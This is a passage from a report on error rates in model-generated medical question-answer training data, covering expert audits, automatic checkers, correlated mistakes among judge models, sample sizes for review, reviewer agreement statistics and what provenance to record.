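The remaining gap, 80% versus 88%, may come from differences between the tasks, since the reports did not have to explain a diagnosis or suggest alternatives. It may also be due to chance in samples of this size.

### Questions that the source does not answer

Colelough and colleagues cite *RealMedQA* (Kell, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) for a result that differs from what the paper describes. They say clinicians accepted only 19% of 1,200 generated pairs, which would be a much more alarming figure.

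Kell and colleagues used recommendations from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence as the answers. Six people, from first-year medical students to first-year doctors, wrote questions for them, as did GPT-3.5-Turbo. Four of the six then judged a sample of the pairs without knowing whether a person or the model had written each question. A pair was "ideal" if the question was completely plausible as something a doctor would ask and the recommendation completely answered it.

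| Who wrote the question | Pairs judged | Ideal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Students and junior doctors | 800 | 178 (22%) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 400 | 52 (13%) |
| Total | 1,200 | 230 (19%) |

People wrote two thirds of the questions behind the 19%. The study measured whether the questions were realistic and whether the answers fitted them. Every answer was official guideline text, so the other 81% is not a rate of false answers. The model did worse than the people, perhaps partly because the team asked it for 20 questions per recommendation and asked people for no more than five. However, an ideal pair from the model cost about half as much as one from people.

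It is easy to write a question that a passage only partly answers. For example, the instructions for the question writers included a recommendation on drugs for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction, in which the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. One of the sample questions was "What treatment should I use for heart failure?" The recommendation does not answer that question for patients with other forms of heart failure.

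The judges often disagreed about what counted as an answer. Their agreement was 0.24 for the model's questions and 0.30 for those written by people, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Newer generators

GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-70B are old models, and newer ones seem to make fewer plain mistakes. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 675 pairs about the records of 68 Stanford patients. A model first extracted facts from the notes, and each answer had to rest on those facts alone. Two physicians independently reviewed every pair. They judged 92.0% of the answers consistent with the patient's chart and 89.8% complete, so omissions were slightly more common than inconsistencies.

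The team kept 508 pairs, or 75%. Some of the others were dropped for irrelevant questions rather than wrong answers, as the physicians considered only 83.7% of the questions clinically relevant. The rule for keeping an answer was fairly lenient, since only one of the two reviewers had to find nothing missing, invented or irrelevant. The final set may therefore include answers that the other reviewer objected to.

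*Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rewrite radiology reports with either a clinically significant error or a harmless change. A clinician checked 400 of the rewritten reports and flagged 28 (7%). Half the reports were supposed to contain an error, so a flag meant that the change or its label was unsuitable.

For *MedMosaic* (2026), a test about medical audio, two health professionals reviewed 145 generated pairs. They accepted 72.4% unchanged, asked for minor revisions to 22.8% and rejected 4.8%. Many of the revisions concerned wording, so the share of pairs with a medical error was probably well below the 27.6% that needed some change.

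Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in 2025, and developers now have stronger models. Audits take months of experts' time, so published error rates are usually for models that are no longer the best available.

### Errors in human-written answers

Data written by people has errors too. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to score the safety of answers in HealthCareMagic, a collection of about 100,000 exchanges between patients and doctors that Li and colleagues had used to train ChatDoctor. On a scale from 1 (safest) to 5, only 27.68% of the answers scored 1 or 2, which the paper calls relatively safe.

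Some of the answers are dangerous. A parent wrote that a ten-year-old on antibiotics for a double ear infection was sweaty and cold to the touch, with a temperature of 93.8°F (34.3°C). The reply was that a low temperature was generally harmless and that the boy would be "normal shortly". Another patient had a swollen, tender neck 36 hours after a partial root canal and asked whether to fly and go diving. The doctor prescribed an antibiotic and painkillers and saw no need to postpone the trip. Clinicians checked the model's criticisms of both answers.

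The 27.68% figure still makes the doctors look worse than they were. Shi and colleagues took the scoring rules from a test of AI assistants, and those rules penalize prescribing a specific drug or dose, which is part of a doctor's job. To score 1, an answer had to decline the request or redirect the patient. The team found 88.8% agreement between a model's safety judgments and those of clinicians, but that model was GPT-4, and it was scoring answers by other models. Some defects may not have come from the doctors. For example, the antibiotic Augmentin appears as "Augmenting", which looks like an automatic spelling correction.

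People do not always do better than models in direct comparisons either. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, reviewers rated answers to Kenyan cases for agreement with medical guidelines. The clinicians' answers averaged 2.86, while the models' averages ranged from 4.25 to 4.72. The study compared answers to given cases rather than complete pairs, but the results suggest that having busy clinicians write the pairs instead of a model would not automatically make a dataset more accurate.

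Fairly few studies compare model-written material with experts' work. Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues (2026), in *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, reviewed 72 studies in which models wrote cases, exam questions and simulation scenarios for teaching. Only 19 made this comparison. Recurring faults included wrong treatments, incomplete patient histories and questions with more than one right answer.

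### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The tasks differ too much for these percentages to show that one generator is safer than another. Even within the National Library of Medicine study, the hallucination rate was 19.7% when a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the pairs and 9.3% when a model of that size only answered the questions. The highest figure, Stinard's finding that 56% of reference answers were defective, concerns answers that software derived from labels it had assigned to hospital notes, not answers composed by a language model. The questions also concentrated on difficult matters such as negation and timing. Stinard did the audit alone and had also built the system under test.

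The error rate can depend heavily on what counts as an error. *SafeMed-R1* (2026) reports that 160 physicians reviewed 362,130 candidate pairs and retained 311,088. Of the retained pairs, it reports that 81% needed no edits, 16% needed revision and 3% were beyond repair and removed. The paper does not explain why the removed pairs are counted among those retained. Only 0.44% of the pairs with complete scores received the lowest mark for medical accuracy. The error rate could therefore be 0.44% if only the lowest accuracy mark counts, 19% if every retained pair that needed revision or removal counts, or about 30% if the discarded candidates count too.

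Reviewers also reject pairs for reasons other than error. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), physicians rejected 60 of 110 model-written ethical dilemmas, often because the case depended on medical evidence rather than a conflict of values. In *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a lawyer and two law students accepted 312 of 697 legal pairs, and legal errors were one of their four main reasons for rejection.

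Error rates also depend on the unit counted. The cardiology reviewers counted claims, while most other audits count whole pairs. The cardiology sample deliberately included extra claims that a second checker had disputed. After correcting for this, the paper estimates that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong. If errors were independent, an answer with ten such claims would contain at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − 0.032)¹⁰, or about 28%.

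Reviewers also differ in knowledge and standards. A medical student may miss an error that a pulmonologist would catch, and researchers who check their own data have a reason to be generous. Zouakia and colleagues found accuracy reported as a mean of 4.45 out of 5, as 80% of items meeting the criteria, and as scores between 9.59 and 10 out of 10. These measures can't be reliably converted into one another.

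Finally, an error rate gives every error the same weight. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, judged medical answers containing errors that a model had deliberately inserted. They largely agreed that wrong doses and thresholds could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, but disagreed more about invented evidence, overconfidence and extra diagnoses. The few shifted thresholds in the cardiology answers could therefore do more harm than the elaborations in the StethoLM pairs, even though the elaborations are far more frequent.

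## Which errors can automatic checks catch?

Few teams can ask experts to read several hundred thousand pairs, so developers use programs and other models to remove the bad ones. Some checkers only search for forbidden phrases, while others compare every statement with a source. Even a good checker misses some wrong pairs.

### What a filter leaves behind

The error rate among the kept pairs depends on the share of wrong pairs that the checker catches and the share of good pairs that it rejects by mistake. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 pairs and 200 of them (20%) are wrong. A checker that catches 80% of the wrong pairs lets 40 through. If it also rejects 10% of the 800 good pairs, 720 remain. The developer keeps 760 pairs, of which 40 (5.3%) are wrong.

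Now suppose the checker shares the generator's knowledge gaps and catches only 40% of the wrong pairs. It lets 120 wrong pairs through, which is 14.3% of the 840 pairs it accepts. Because this checker rejects fewer pairs than the first one, a developer who looked only at the number of rejections might think the generator had done better.

In general, if e is the error rate before filtering, c is the share of wrong pairs caught and r is the share of good pairs rejected, the error rate afterwards is

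e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − r)]

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure a checker by its "verifier gain", which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share correct before checking. The gain is 14.7 percentage points for the first checker above and 5.7 for the second. They tested 37 models and found that a checker's accuracy was a poor guide to its gain. In the example, the second checker judges 800 of the 1,000 pairs correctly. A program that accepted every pair would also judge 800 correctly, but its gain would be zero because it would remove no errors.

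### Format rules

The easiest checks to run are format rules, such as the *MIRIAD* filter for phrases like "according to the passage". Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also tracked how often each option was correct in their multiple-choice questions, since a model could learn to prefer B if B were correct too often.

These rules don't test the medicine, so the false answer that metformin is safe to start at any eGFR above 30 would pass.

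### Matching an official answer

When a question had an official answer, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues let the generator try up to eight times, stopping once a text-matching program found that answer in its response. They set the temperature, which controls how much the tries vary, to 0.7. This check catches wrong final answers, as long as the official answer is right.

Checking answers against the official key can also let through a lucky guess. If a generator has probability p of giving the official answer on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one match in eight tries is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. A generator that guessed at random among four options would therefore match the key for 90% of the questions. The corpus's actual generator scored about 69% on test questions from Indian medical entrance exams, which supply 84% of the public questions in the corpus. If the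 training questions from those exams are about as hard, nearly a third would need more than one try. False reasoning is probably most common in the answers that match only after a failed try.

*MedCoast* (2026) provides some direct evidence that a correct answer can come with wrong reasoning. In a manual review of 50 outputs from a system for biomedical questions, it reports errors of medical knowledge in some of the 20 outputs whose final answer was correct, though 20 is too few to give a reliable rate.

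If the answer key is wrong, the check rejects correct answers until the generator gives the same wrong answer. The generator wrote 384,800 of the questions in this corpus, and these have no official key. Any key for them would also have to come from the generator, so agreement with it would show that the generator was consistent, not that its answers were correct.

### Finding the passage again

A question can be useless even if its answer is true. For example, "What should the starting dose be?" could refer to any drug. Round-trip retrieval detects this problem by using the question as a search query.

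In *SimRAG*, Xu, Liu and colleagues had a model pick a short answer from a document and then write a question for it. They searched the whole document collection with the question and kept the pair only if the answer appeared in the top results. In their example, a document about caries (tooth decay) yields the question "Where does Caries cause structural changes?" and the answer "dental hard tissue". The paper's introduction describes a stricter rule, under which the original passage must be among the top results, but the methods section accepts any top result that contains the answer.

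Both rules reject vague questions, because the search returns documents on other subjects, but they don't test whether the answer is right. Suppose a generator writes a question about the eGFR below which doctors must not give metformin, with 45 as the answer. The correct figure is 30. The search will probably still return the kidney passage, which contains the number 45, so the pair passes.

Xu and colleagues give a real example of this kind of misreading. The source passage described research on cognitive behavioral therapy for autistic adults and added that children had benefited too. Llama 3 8B, before any extra training, wrote a question asking which age group the research focused on and gave the answer as "children". That word appears in the passage, so a check that only searches the passage for the answer would accept it.

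The check can also reject good pairs, for example when a correct answer uses different words from the documents. Filtering still raised the average medical score of Xu and colleagues' model and made training faster, though the model also did well without filtering.

### Matching quotations word for word

A program can easily check whether a quotation is real by searching for it in the source. The September 2026 study *Verifiable by Construction* tested how well this check works. Fourteen models answered 222 generated questions using four US guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, and had to attach a quotation to every claim. Developers can apply the same check to training data, although the models in this study were only answering questions.

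First, a program searched the guideline for each quotation, allowing small differences in formatting and an ellipsis in the middle. Then a judge model, given only the claim and its quotations, assessed whether the quotations supported every point in the claim. Finally, for claims with unsupported additions, a model searched the guideline sections for the missing support.

| Model | Claims with a real quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Claims fully supported after the search |
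|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

The matching program caught many faulty quotations from the smaller models. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 69.0% of quotations passed. All 1,065 quotations from Claude Opus 5 passed, but they fully supported only 37.1% of its claims.

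Most of the shortfall came from unsupported additions. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation" to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. The quotation included the aspirin recommendation but not the 12-week start. Another 40 of the model's claims made a recommendation sound stronger than it was.

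Much of the missing support was elsewhere in the guideline, and the model had quoted too little of it, so the 37.1% is not a rate of unfaithful statements, let alone false ones. If a developer applied these checks to training pairs, requiring full support from the quotation would discard many faithful pairs, but requiring only a real quotation would let unsupported additions through.

The judge model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, agreed closely with two of the researchers on a sample of 70 claims. It also searched for missing support, so the last column depends on its judgment too.

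### Models that compare a claim with a source

Large models can judge whether a source supports a claim, but running them on millions of claim-source pairs is expensive. *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models for this job entirely on generated data.

GPT-4o-mini wrote two claims for each of one million abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical papers. The abstract should support one claim and refute the other. A search program then found ten related papers for every claim, which matters because papers disagree. For example, one generated claim was that the drug aprotinin reduces blood loss in liver transplants more than a rival drug does, but one of the related papers had the opposite result.

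GPT-4o-mini rated each claim against each paper from −2 (strong contradiction) to +2 (strong agreement). If the papers found for a claim received mixed ratings, two stronger models also rated them. The team kept a rating if two of the three models gave it and the third was within one point. This left 1.5 million training examples.

To check the generated ratings, three people with biomedical training rated 100 examples separately and then settled their disagreements by discussion. The generated ratings matched the final ones in 74 cases, or 87 when the team counted only whether a paper supported a claim, contradicted it or did neither. The annotators' own first ratings matched the final ones less often than the generated ratings did. But the team had already discarded examples on which the models disagreed, so the 100 were probably easier than average.

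On five test sets with 14,274 claims and sources, the two small models averaged 72.8% and 73.2% accuracy, up from about 51% before the training. Much larger models, including GPT-5, scored between 71.7% and 73.6%. The true accuracy may be higher. Two reviewers examined 200 of the supposed mistakes and attributed about 70% to unclear claims or to cases where the model's answer was also acceptable.

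A checker like this can catch contradictions that quotation matching misses. Whether it catches unsupported additions depends on how much agreement with the source it requires. One test claim named four treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder, but the source covered only two. The model rated this as partial agreement, which the researchers count as support. A developer who wants to remove unsupported additions would have to accept only claims rated as strong agreement.

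Jin and colleagues also ran one of their models on about 57,000 citations in published clinical guidelines, and it flagged about 5% as contradicting the cited paper. Two reviewers checked 100 of the flags and confirmed 32. The model reads only titles and abstracts, and in some of the other cases the abstract didn't contain enough information to judge the citation. Real contradictions are fairly rare in guidelines, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false flags than true ones. A developer who automatically discarded every flagged pair could lose many good ones.

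### Checking clinical text fact by fact

The checks described so far examine only what an answer contains, so they can't find an important fact that it leaves out. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having physicians choose, for each of 30 hospital patients, three facts that any good discharge summary must include, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up visit. Ten language models then voted on whether a generated summary included each fact and, separately, on whether it contradicted that fact.

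Seven physicians judged the same 90 facts from each of two systems' summaries. For the first system, the models' majority vote had 81% agreement with the physicians' majority, corrected for chance, while a single physician averaged 67% with the majority of the other six. For the second system, the models' agreement was 75%, only about two points higher than a single physician's. These estimates are very uncertain with only 90 facts per system, but the models seem to do this narrow task about as well as one doctor.

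They also caught some subtle errors. One summary described a patient as starting apixaban, omitting that the patient had switched to it from another blood thinner, fondaparinux.

The models check only the three chosen facts, so a summary could include all three and still invent an allergy. Grolleau and colleagues compare their method with VeriFact, which splits a text into single claims and checks each against the patient's record. VeriFact could catch the invented allergy, but the record can be out of date, and the system doesn't identify which facts matter most. The number of claims also depends on which model splits the text. Grolleau and colleagues cite work in which one model found up to 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as another.

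Splitting a text into separate statements can also hide errors that involve several of them. Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026), in *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, asked GPT-4o to advise a woman who takes isotretinoin for acne and thinks she might be pregnant. Isotretinoin can cause severe birth defects. Early in its answer, GPT-4o advised stopping the drug after a positive pregnancy test, but it concluded that she should stop immediately.

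GPT-4o then checked its own answer, split it into 13 claims and rated them all true. OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, did the same. Three pharmacists found 16 claims and rated three of them only mostly true, partly because the answer understated the importance of folic acid in pregnancy. This comparison is slightly unfair, because the models' prompt didn't include "mostly true" as a rating. But when GPT-4o was separately prompted to find inconsistencies, it missed the conflicting advice about when to stop the drug.

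GPT-4o's judgments matched the pharmacists' on all 20 unrelated statements, such as one about whether sumatriptan treats dizziness. So a high score on short true-or-false statements doesn't guarantee that a model will detect problems of urgency or consistency in a longer answer.

### Why two checkers are not two independent checks

Adding a second checker helps less if it comes from the same model family as the first. Two such models usually share a design, a developer and much of their training data, so if the first has learned an old metformin threshold, the second probably has too. If each checker misses 20% of wrong pairs and their mistakes are independent, only 4% (0.2 × 0.2) will get past both, but more will if the checkers tend to miss the same pairs.

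The benefit of a second checker therefore depends on how correlated the two models' mistakes are. If each model misses a share m of the wrong pairs and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share missed by both is m² + ρm(1 − m). The table applies this formula to the 1,000 pairs above, assuming that each checker catches 80% of wrong pairs and rejects 10% of good ones, and that the developer keeps only pairs that both accept.

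| Second checker | Wrong pairs kept | Good pairs kept | Share of kept pairs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 720 | 5.3% |
| Independent of the first | 8 | 648 | 1.2% |
| Correlation of 0.39 | 21 | 676 | 2.9% |
| Makes identical mistakes | 40 | 720 | 5.3% |

The correlation of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which tested nine judge models on the same items and averaged the correlation between the mistakes of each pair. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ, they provide as much evidence as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges, which is 2.18 for these nine. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of those shared mistakes were false reports of a contradiction, which in a filter would discard good pairs rather than admit bad ones.

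Other measurements also show that models make the same mistakes, though the overlap varies with the models and the task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were wrong on the same question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against the 33% expected by chance. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time.

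In law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement, with models that missed a question choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

Lu and colleagues found that gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, slightly larger when it checked those of another model in the same family, and largest when it checked those of a model from a different family. The more similar two models' answers were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes. Some newer models also check their work as they answer, with phrases such as "let me check", which leaves fewer mistakes for a second pass to find.

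But choosing another company's model doesn't remove the problem. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found hints of the same pattern between GPT-4.1 and Claude models on difficult science questions. All four models in that comparison missed six of the 46 questions. The sample was small, and the overlap in wrong answers was not statistically significant in at least one comparison. However, the models were often confident in the answers they shared.

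Medical facts are also hard to check. Checking a mathematical solution is often easier than finding one, and Lu and colleagues measured larger gains on mathematics and logic than on factual recall. A model that checks from memory whether 30 is the right eGFR threshold needs the same knowledge as the model that wrote the claim. Giving the checker the source passage reduces this problem, because it can then compare the two texts.

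A stronger generator will usually write fewer wrong pairs, but a checker may miss a larger share of them. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weak generators made more surface-level errors, such as self-contradictions, which checkers could reject more easily.

### Outdated sources

Most of these checks test whether a pair is faithful to its source, so they don't catch errors that come from an outdated source. If a pair repeats the withdrawn peanut advice, a search using its question will find the old document, and its quotation will match word for word. *Verifiable by Construction* acknowledges this limit.

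A checker that relies on what it learned in training instead of the source might catch the problem, but models tend to be more accurate about older guidelines than recent ones. Comparing the claim with newer documents as well as its source is more promising. Jin and colleagues' models could flag that a newer paper contradicts the old peanut advice, since their training included claims paired with papers other than the original. But they don't assess how well a study was designed or how strong its evidence is, so someone would still have to decide which document to follow.

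## How much expert review is enough, and what must be recorded?

Automatic checks miss some wrong pairs, so developers also ask experts to read a sample. How much the sample shows about the dataset depends mainly on how many pairs the experts read, and hardly at all on the dataset's size.

### What a clean sample proves

If a reviewer reads n randomly chosen pairs and finds no errors, the usual upper limit on the true error rate is about 3/n, unless n is very small. When the true error rate is p, the probability of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, and statisticians usually set the upper limit at the value of p that makes this probability 5%.

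| Pairs read, all clean | Upper limit on the error rate | Wrong pairs possible in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 63,000 |
| 10 | 26% | 26,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

If reviewers find no errors in a random sample of 300 pairs, a developer can be fairly confident that no more than about 1% of the dataset is wrong. *MIRIAD* has 5.8 million pairs, so 1% would still be 58,000 wrong pairs.

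The limit holds only if the reviewer notices every error. A reviewer who notices only 70% of errors would have to read about 430 pairs without finding one to reach the same limit.

It also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful when several pairs come from one source. The generator behind Fully Open Meditron wrote ten questions from each guideline, and an error in interpreting the guideline could make several of the ten wrong. If each source yields m pairs whose errors have a correlation of ρ, n pairs provide about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 300 pairs from 30 guidelines are equivalent to about 81 independent pairs, and the limit rises to 3.7%. A reviewer can avoid this problem by reading one question from each of 300 guidelines.

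If the reviewer does find errors, the sample gives a range. For a share p̂ of accurate pairs among n, and with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval, a standard formula that works for small samples, is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

In the StethoLM audit, Wang and colleagues judged 56 of 70 pairs accurate, which gives a range of 69% to 88%. The range is 31% to 83% for differential diagnosis, where they judged six of ten pairs accurate, and 60% to 98% for detecting particular sounds, where they judged nine of ten accurate. These last two ranges overlap widely.

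The reviewer took equal numbers of pairs from common and rare tasks, so the 80% is an average across tasks. It equals the accuracy of the dataset only if the tasks are equally common or equally accurate. The paper mentions a manual review of about 2% of the dataset, roughly 1,500 pairs, but its error counts come from the 70 pairs. Counts from 1,500 randomly chosen pairs would have narrowed the range to about two percentage points either way.

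### Reading more where errors do more harm

A reviewer who checks a random sample will spend most of their time on the most common kinds of pairs. For example, if 5,000 pairs in a dataset of 100,000 concern drug doses and the rest are definitions and background, a random sample of 300 will include only about 15 dose pairs. The table compares this with a sample that deliberately includes more dose pairs, assuming that the reviewer finds no errors in either.

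| Pairs read | Dose pairs that could be wrong | Other pairs that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 15 on doses, 285 others | Up to 905 (18.1%) | Up to 993 (1.0%) |
| 240 on doses, 60 others | Up to 62 (1.2%) | Up to 4,627 (4.9%) |

The second sample could leave more errors in total, but far fewer dose errors. If a wrong dose does h times as much harm as another error, the worst-case harm is 905h + 993 for the random sample and 62h + 4,627 for the second, which is lower whenever h is above 4.3. A wrong dose of a blood thinner can kill a patient, while a clumsy definition of anemia probably won't hurt anyone, so most developers should review doses much more heavily than other content.

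A reviewer can read all of the most dangerous pairs and every question in a small test set. At two minutes per question, a 120-question test would take four hours.

### Three pairs per prompt template

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues call their corpus "clinician-audited". Four physicians reviewed the generation prompts and three sample pairs for each prompt template. They read the pairs independently, then settled disagreements by discussion. Together, they had experience in emergency medicine, infectious disease, pediatrics, surgery and other fields, in Europe, the United States and several African settings.

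Their review led to four changes:

- The team refined the rules on "controversial" and "outdated" content so that the generator would keep treatments that are still standard where resources are scarce.
- Questions had to describe how the disease had progressed and where the patient was, because the likely diagnosis depends on both.
- Questions could contain realistic distractions, but answers had to keep strictly to the evidence.
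- The team excluded weak sources, such as the WikiDoc site that supplied part of MedAlpaca, and phrasing that was too specific to the United States.

These faults are in the instructions, so they can affect a large share of the output, and a few pairs are enough to reveal them. If a fault affects half the pairs from a template, three pairs will include at least one example 88% of the time (1 − 0.5³). But if 1% of the answers contain a wrong dose, three pairs will include one only 3% of the time. The researchers acknowledge this limit, describing their audit as "bounding systematic but not item-level errors".

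About 384,800 pairs, or 64% of the corpus, are generated. For a single template, three clean pairs would put the upper limit on its error rate at 63%. Even if the team had used 20 templates and all 60 pairs had been clean, the limit would have been 4.9%, or nearly 19,000 pairs. The physicians also read their samples before the full-scale generation, and the team then changed the prompts. The changes probably improved the corpus, but the audit can't be used to estimate how many errors remain in the pairs from the revised prompts.

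### What checking costs

Colelough and colleagues reported that generating one of their textbook pairs with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model cost $0.28 to $0.36 in computing, depending on the cloud provider. Having a medically trained annotator check the pair cost $0.68, or about two minutes' work at the study's rate of $20 an hour.

They also give a figure of $2.65 for a longer job in their second experiment, in which clinicians ranked eight models' answers to a question and labeled each one good, okay or bad. The team concludes that checking costs more than ten times as much as generation. For the model whose computing time they measured, that is true only if both jobs count as checking ($3.33 against $0.28). Checking a pair once costs roughly twice as much as generating it.

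Checking a sample of 300 pairs at $0.68 each would cost about $200 and take ten hours. Checking all 384,800 generated pairs in Fully Open Meditron would cost about $262,000 and take 13,000 hours, or more than six years of full-time work for one person. Few academic teams can afford that, but most could afford the sample. The real costs are probably higher, because physicians earn more than $20 an hour and a patient's case takes longer to check than a textbook paragraph. At $120 an hour and the same time per pair, the sample would cost about $1,200.

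### What agreement between reviewers shows

Nazar recommends that two people review each pair independently, after a trial round to make sure they understand the instructions the same way. Colelough and colleagues used two measures of agreement on relevance to general practice for the pairs that two annotators rated. Weighted Cohen's kappa was 0.94, which is nearly perfect, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.02, which is barely better than chance.

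The raw count looks excellent. Two annotators rated 2,501 pairs and disagreed on only 72 of them, or 2.9%. But almost every pair received the top rating, and two people who always give the top rating will agree without reading anything. Kappa corrects for this with the formula

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose that each of the 72 disagreements was between a top rating and a lower one, and that the annotators never agreed on a lower rating. Then 72 of the 5,002 ratings were low, and chance alone would produce agreement on 97.16% of pairs. The observed agreement was 97.12%, which gives a kappa of about −0.01, close to the Fleiss figure. When one annotator gave a pair a low rating, the other almost never did.

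The 0.94 is harder to explain. Weighted kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, while the Fleiss measure in the paper treats them alike. But weighting reduces the disagreement expected by chance as well as the disagreement observed, so it can't by itself raise the result from near zero to 0.94. The 0.94 is an average over pairs of raters, and it may be high because in some pairs both raters gave only top ratings. The formula then becomes 0/0, which the software may have counted as perfect agreement.

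The two measures are much closer for the validity of true-or-false pairs, at 0.87 and 0.84. The annotators disagreed on 7.4% of these pairs, so Fleiss' kappa could be as high as 0.84 only if they often used both verdicts.

High agreement on pairs that are nearly all good doesn't show that reviewers can spot the bad ones. A developer can test this by planting pairs with known errors in the sample and counting how many each reviewer finds. The developer can also use the share found to estimate the detection rate, which is needed to correct the upper limit on errors.

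Agreement was weak when clinicians ranked the eight models' answers. The average rank correlation was between 0.06 and 0.18, depending on the type of question. With correlations this low, two clinicians would order only 53% to 59% of pairs of answers the same way, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement was good only when clinicians labeled answers "good", "okay" or "bad", for which kappa was about 0.6, although the team describes agreement in this experiment as good.

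### Average scores

Some teams report an average score instead of an error rate. For *CURE-MED*, Onyame, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to write questions in 13 languages from MedlinePlus, a US government health website, and finished with 15,774 question-answer pairs. Physicians, advanced medical students and nursing doctoral candidates scored medical correctness from 1 (completely inaccurate or misleading) to 5 (fully accurate and reliable), with 4 meaning minor issues. Native speakers scored the language on a similar scale. The reviewers also revised culture-specific terms and removed translation errors and medically inappropriate content. The reviewers were volunteers who received 50 to 100 pairs at a time and could skip any, so the most difficult pairs may have fewer scores.

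Medical correctness averaged 4.89 out of 5. Six languages, including Spanish, Swahili and Yoruba, scored 5.00. The lowest scores were for Amharic (4.45), Turkish (4.60) and Thai (4.70).

An average of 4.89 could mean that 11 in every 100 pairs have minor issues, or that about three are completely wrong, with the rest perfect in either case. The Amharic score could likewise mean that 55 in every 100 have minor issues, or that about 14 are completely wrong. Readers need the number of pairs at each score to tell these cases apart.

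The averages may also be based on few pairs. Each is a multiple of 0.04 or 0.05, as expected if reviewers scored 25 or 20 pairs per language. The researchers report that people verified the whole dataset, so the scores might come from a small part of that work. If so, a perfect average of 5.00 from 25 pairs would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 11%.

Onyame and colleagues suggest that some languages scored lower because they have fewer resources, meaning less text for models to learn from. But Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba, which they place in their lowest-resource group, scored between 4.96 and 5.00. The Amharic, Turkish and Thai reviewers may instead have been stricter. The medical and language scores are also identical to two decimal places for nine of the 13 languages. Some of those are perfect fives, but matching scores of 4.45, 4.60 and 4.70 would be surprising if two groups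 had worked separately.

Careful review became more important in this project after the team, to keep only difficult questions, discarded those that three small models all answered correctly. A question with a wrong answer key usually passes this filter, because the models are unlikely to all choose the wrong answer marked as correct. If 20 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys and the filter removes 500 of the others, the share of wrong keys doubles from 2% to 4%.

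### What to record

Unless developers record where a pair came from and what happened to it, reviewers can't check it properly or find it again when medical advice changes. The table shows what a record might contain for the metformin pair about a patient with an eGFR of 38.

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Source, version and date | US metformin label, 2016 revision, passage on kidney function | Finding the pair when the label changes |
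| Generator | Model name, version and settings | Finding other pairs that may share its mistakes |
| Prompt | Guideline template, second version | Removing pairs written before a correction |
| Checks passed | Quotation found in source; answer accepted on the third try | Choosing which pairs to review first |
| Reviewer | Pharmacist, with date, score and whether the passage was visible | Judging how much the approval is worth |

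Nazar recommends recording which model produced each example and keeping the source alongside it, so that developers can update only the affected pairs when the source changes. For example, the metformin label changed in 2016, and a developer who had kept the sources could find every pair written from the old label in one search. Without the sources, the developer might search for the old creatinine limits and miss an answer such as "Avoid metformin in kidney disease", which doesn't mention them.

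The reviewer field should state what the person was asked to judge, because "approved" alone could mean that an answer was faithful to its source or that it was medically correct. Colelough and colleagues' annotators saw the source paragraph and could check whether an answer was faithful to it. *CURE-MED* instructed reviewers to check correctness by comparing answers with standard medical knowledge.

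Developers should also keep the pairs they reject and the original versions of those they correct. Otherwise, nobody can later calculate how often the generator was wrong.

### What regulators ask for

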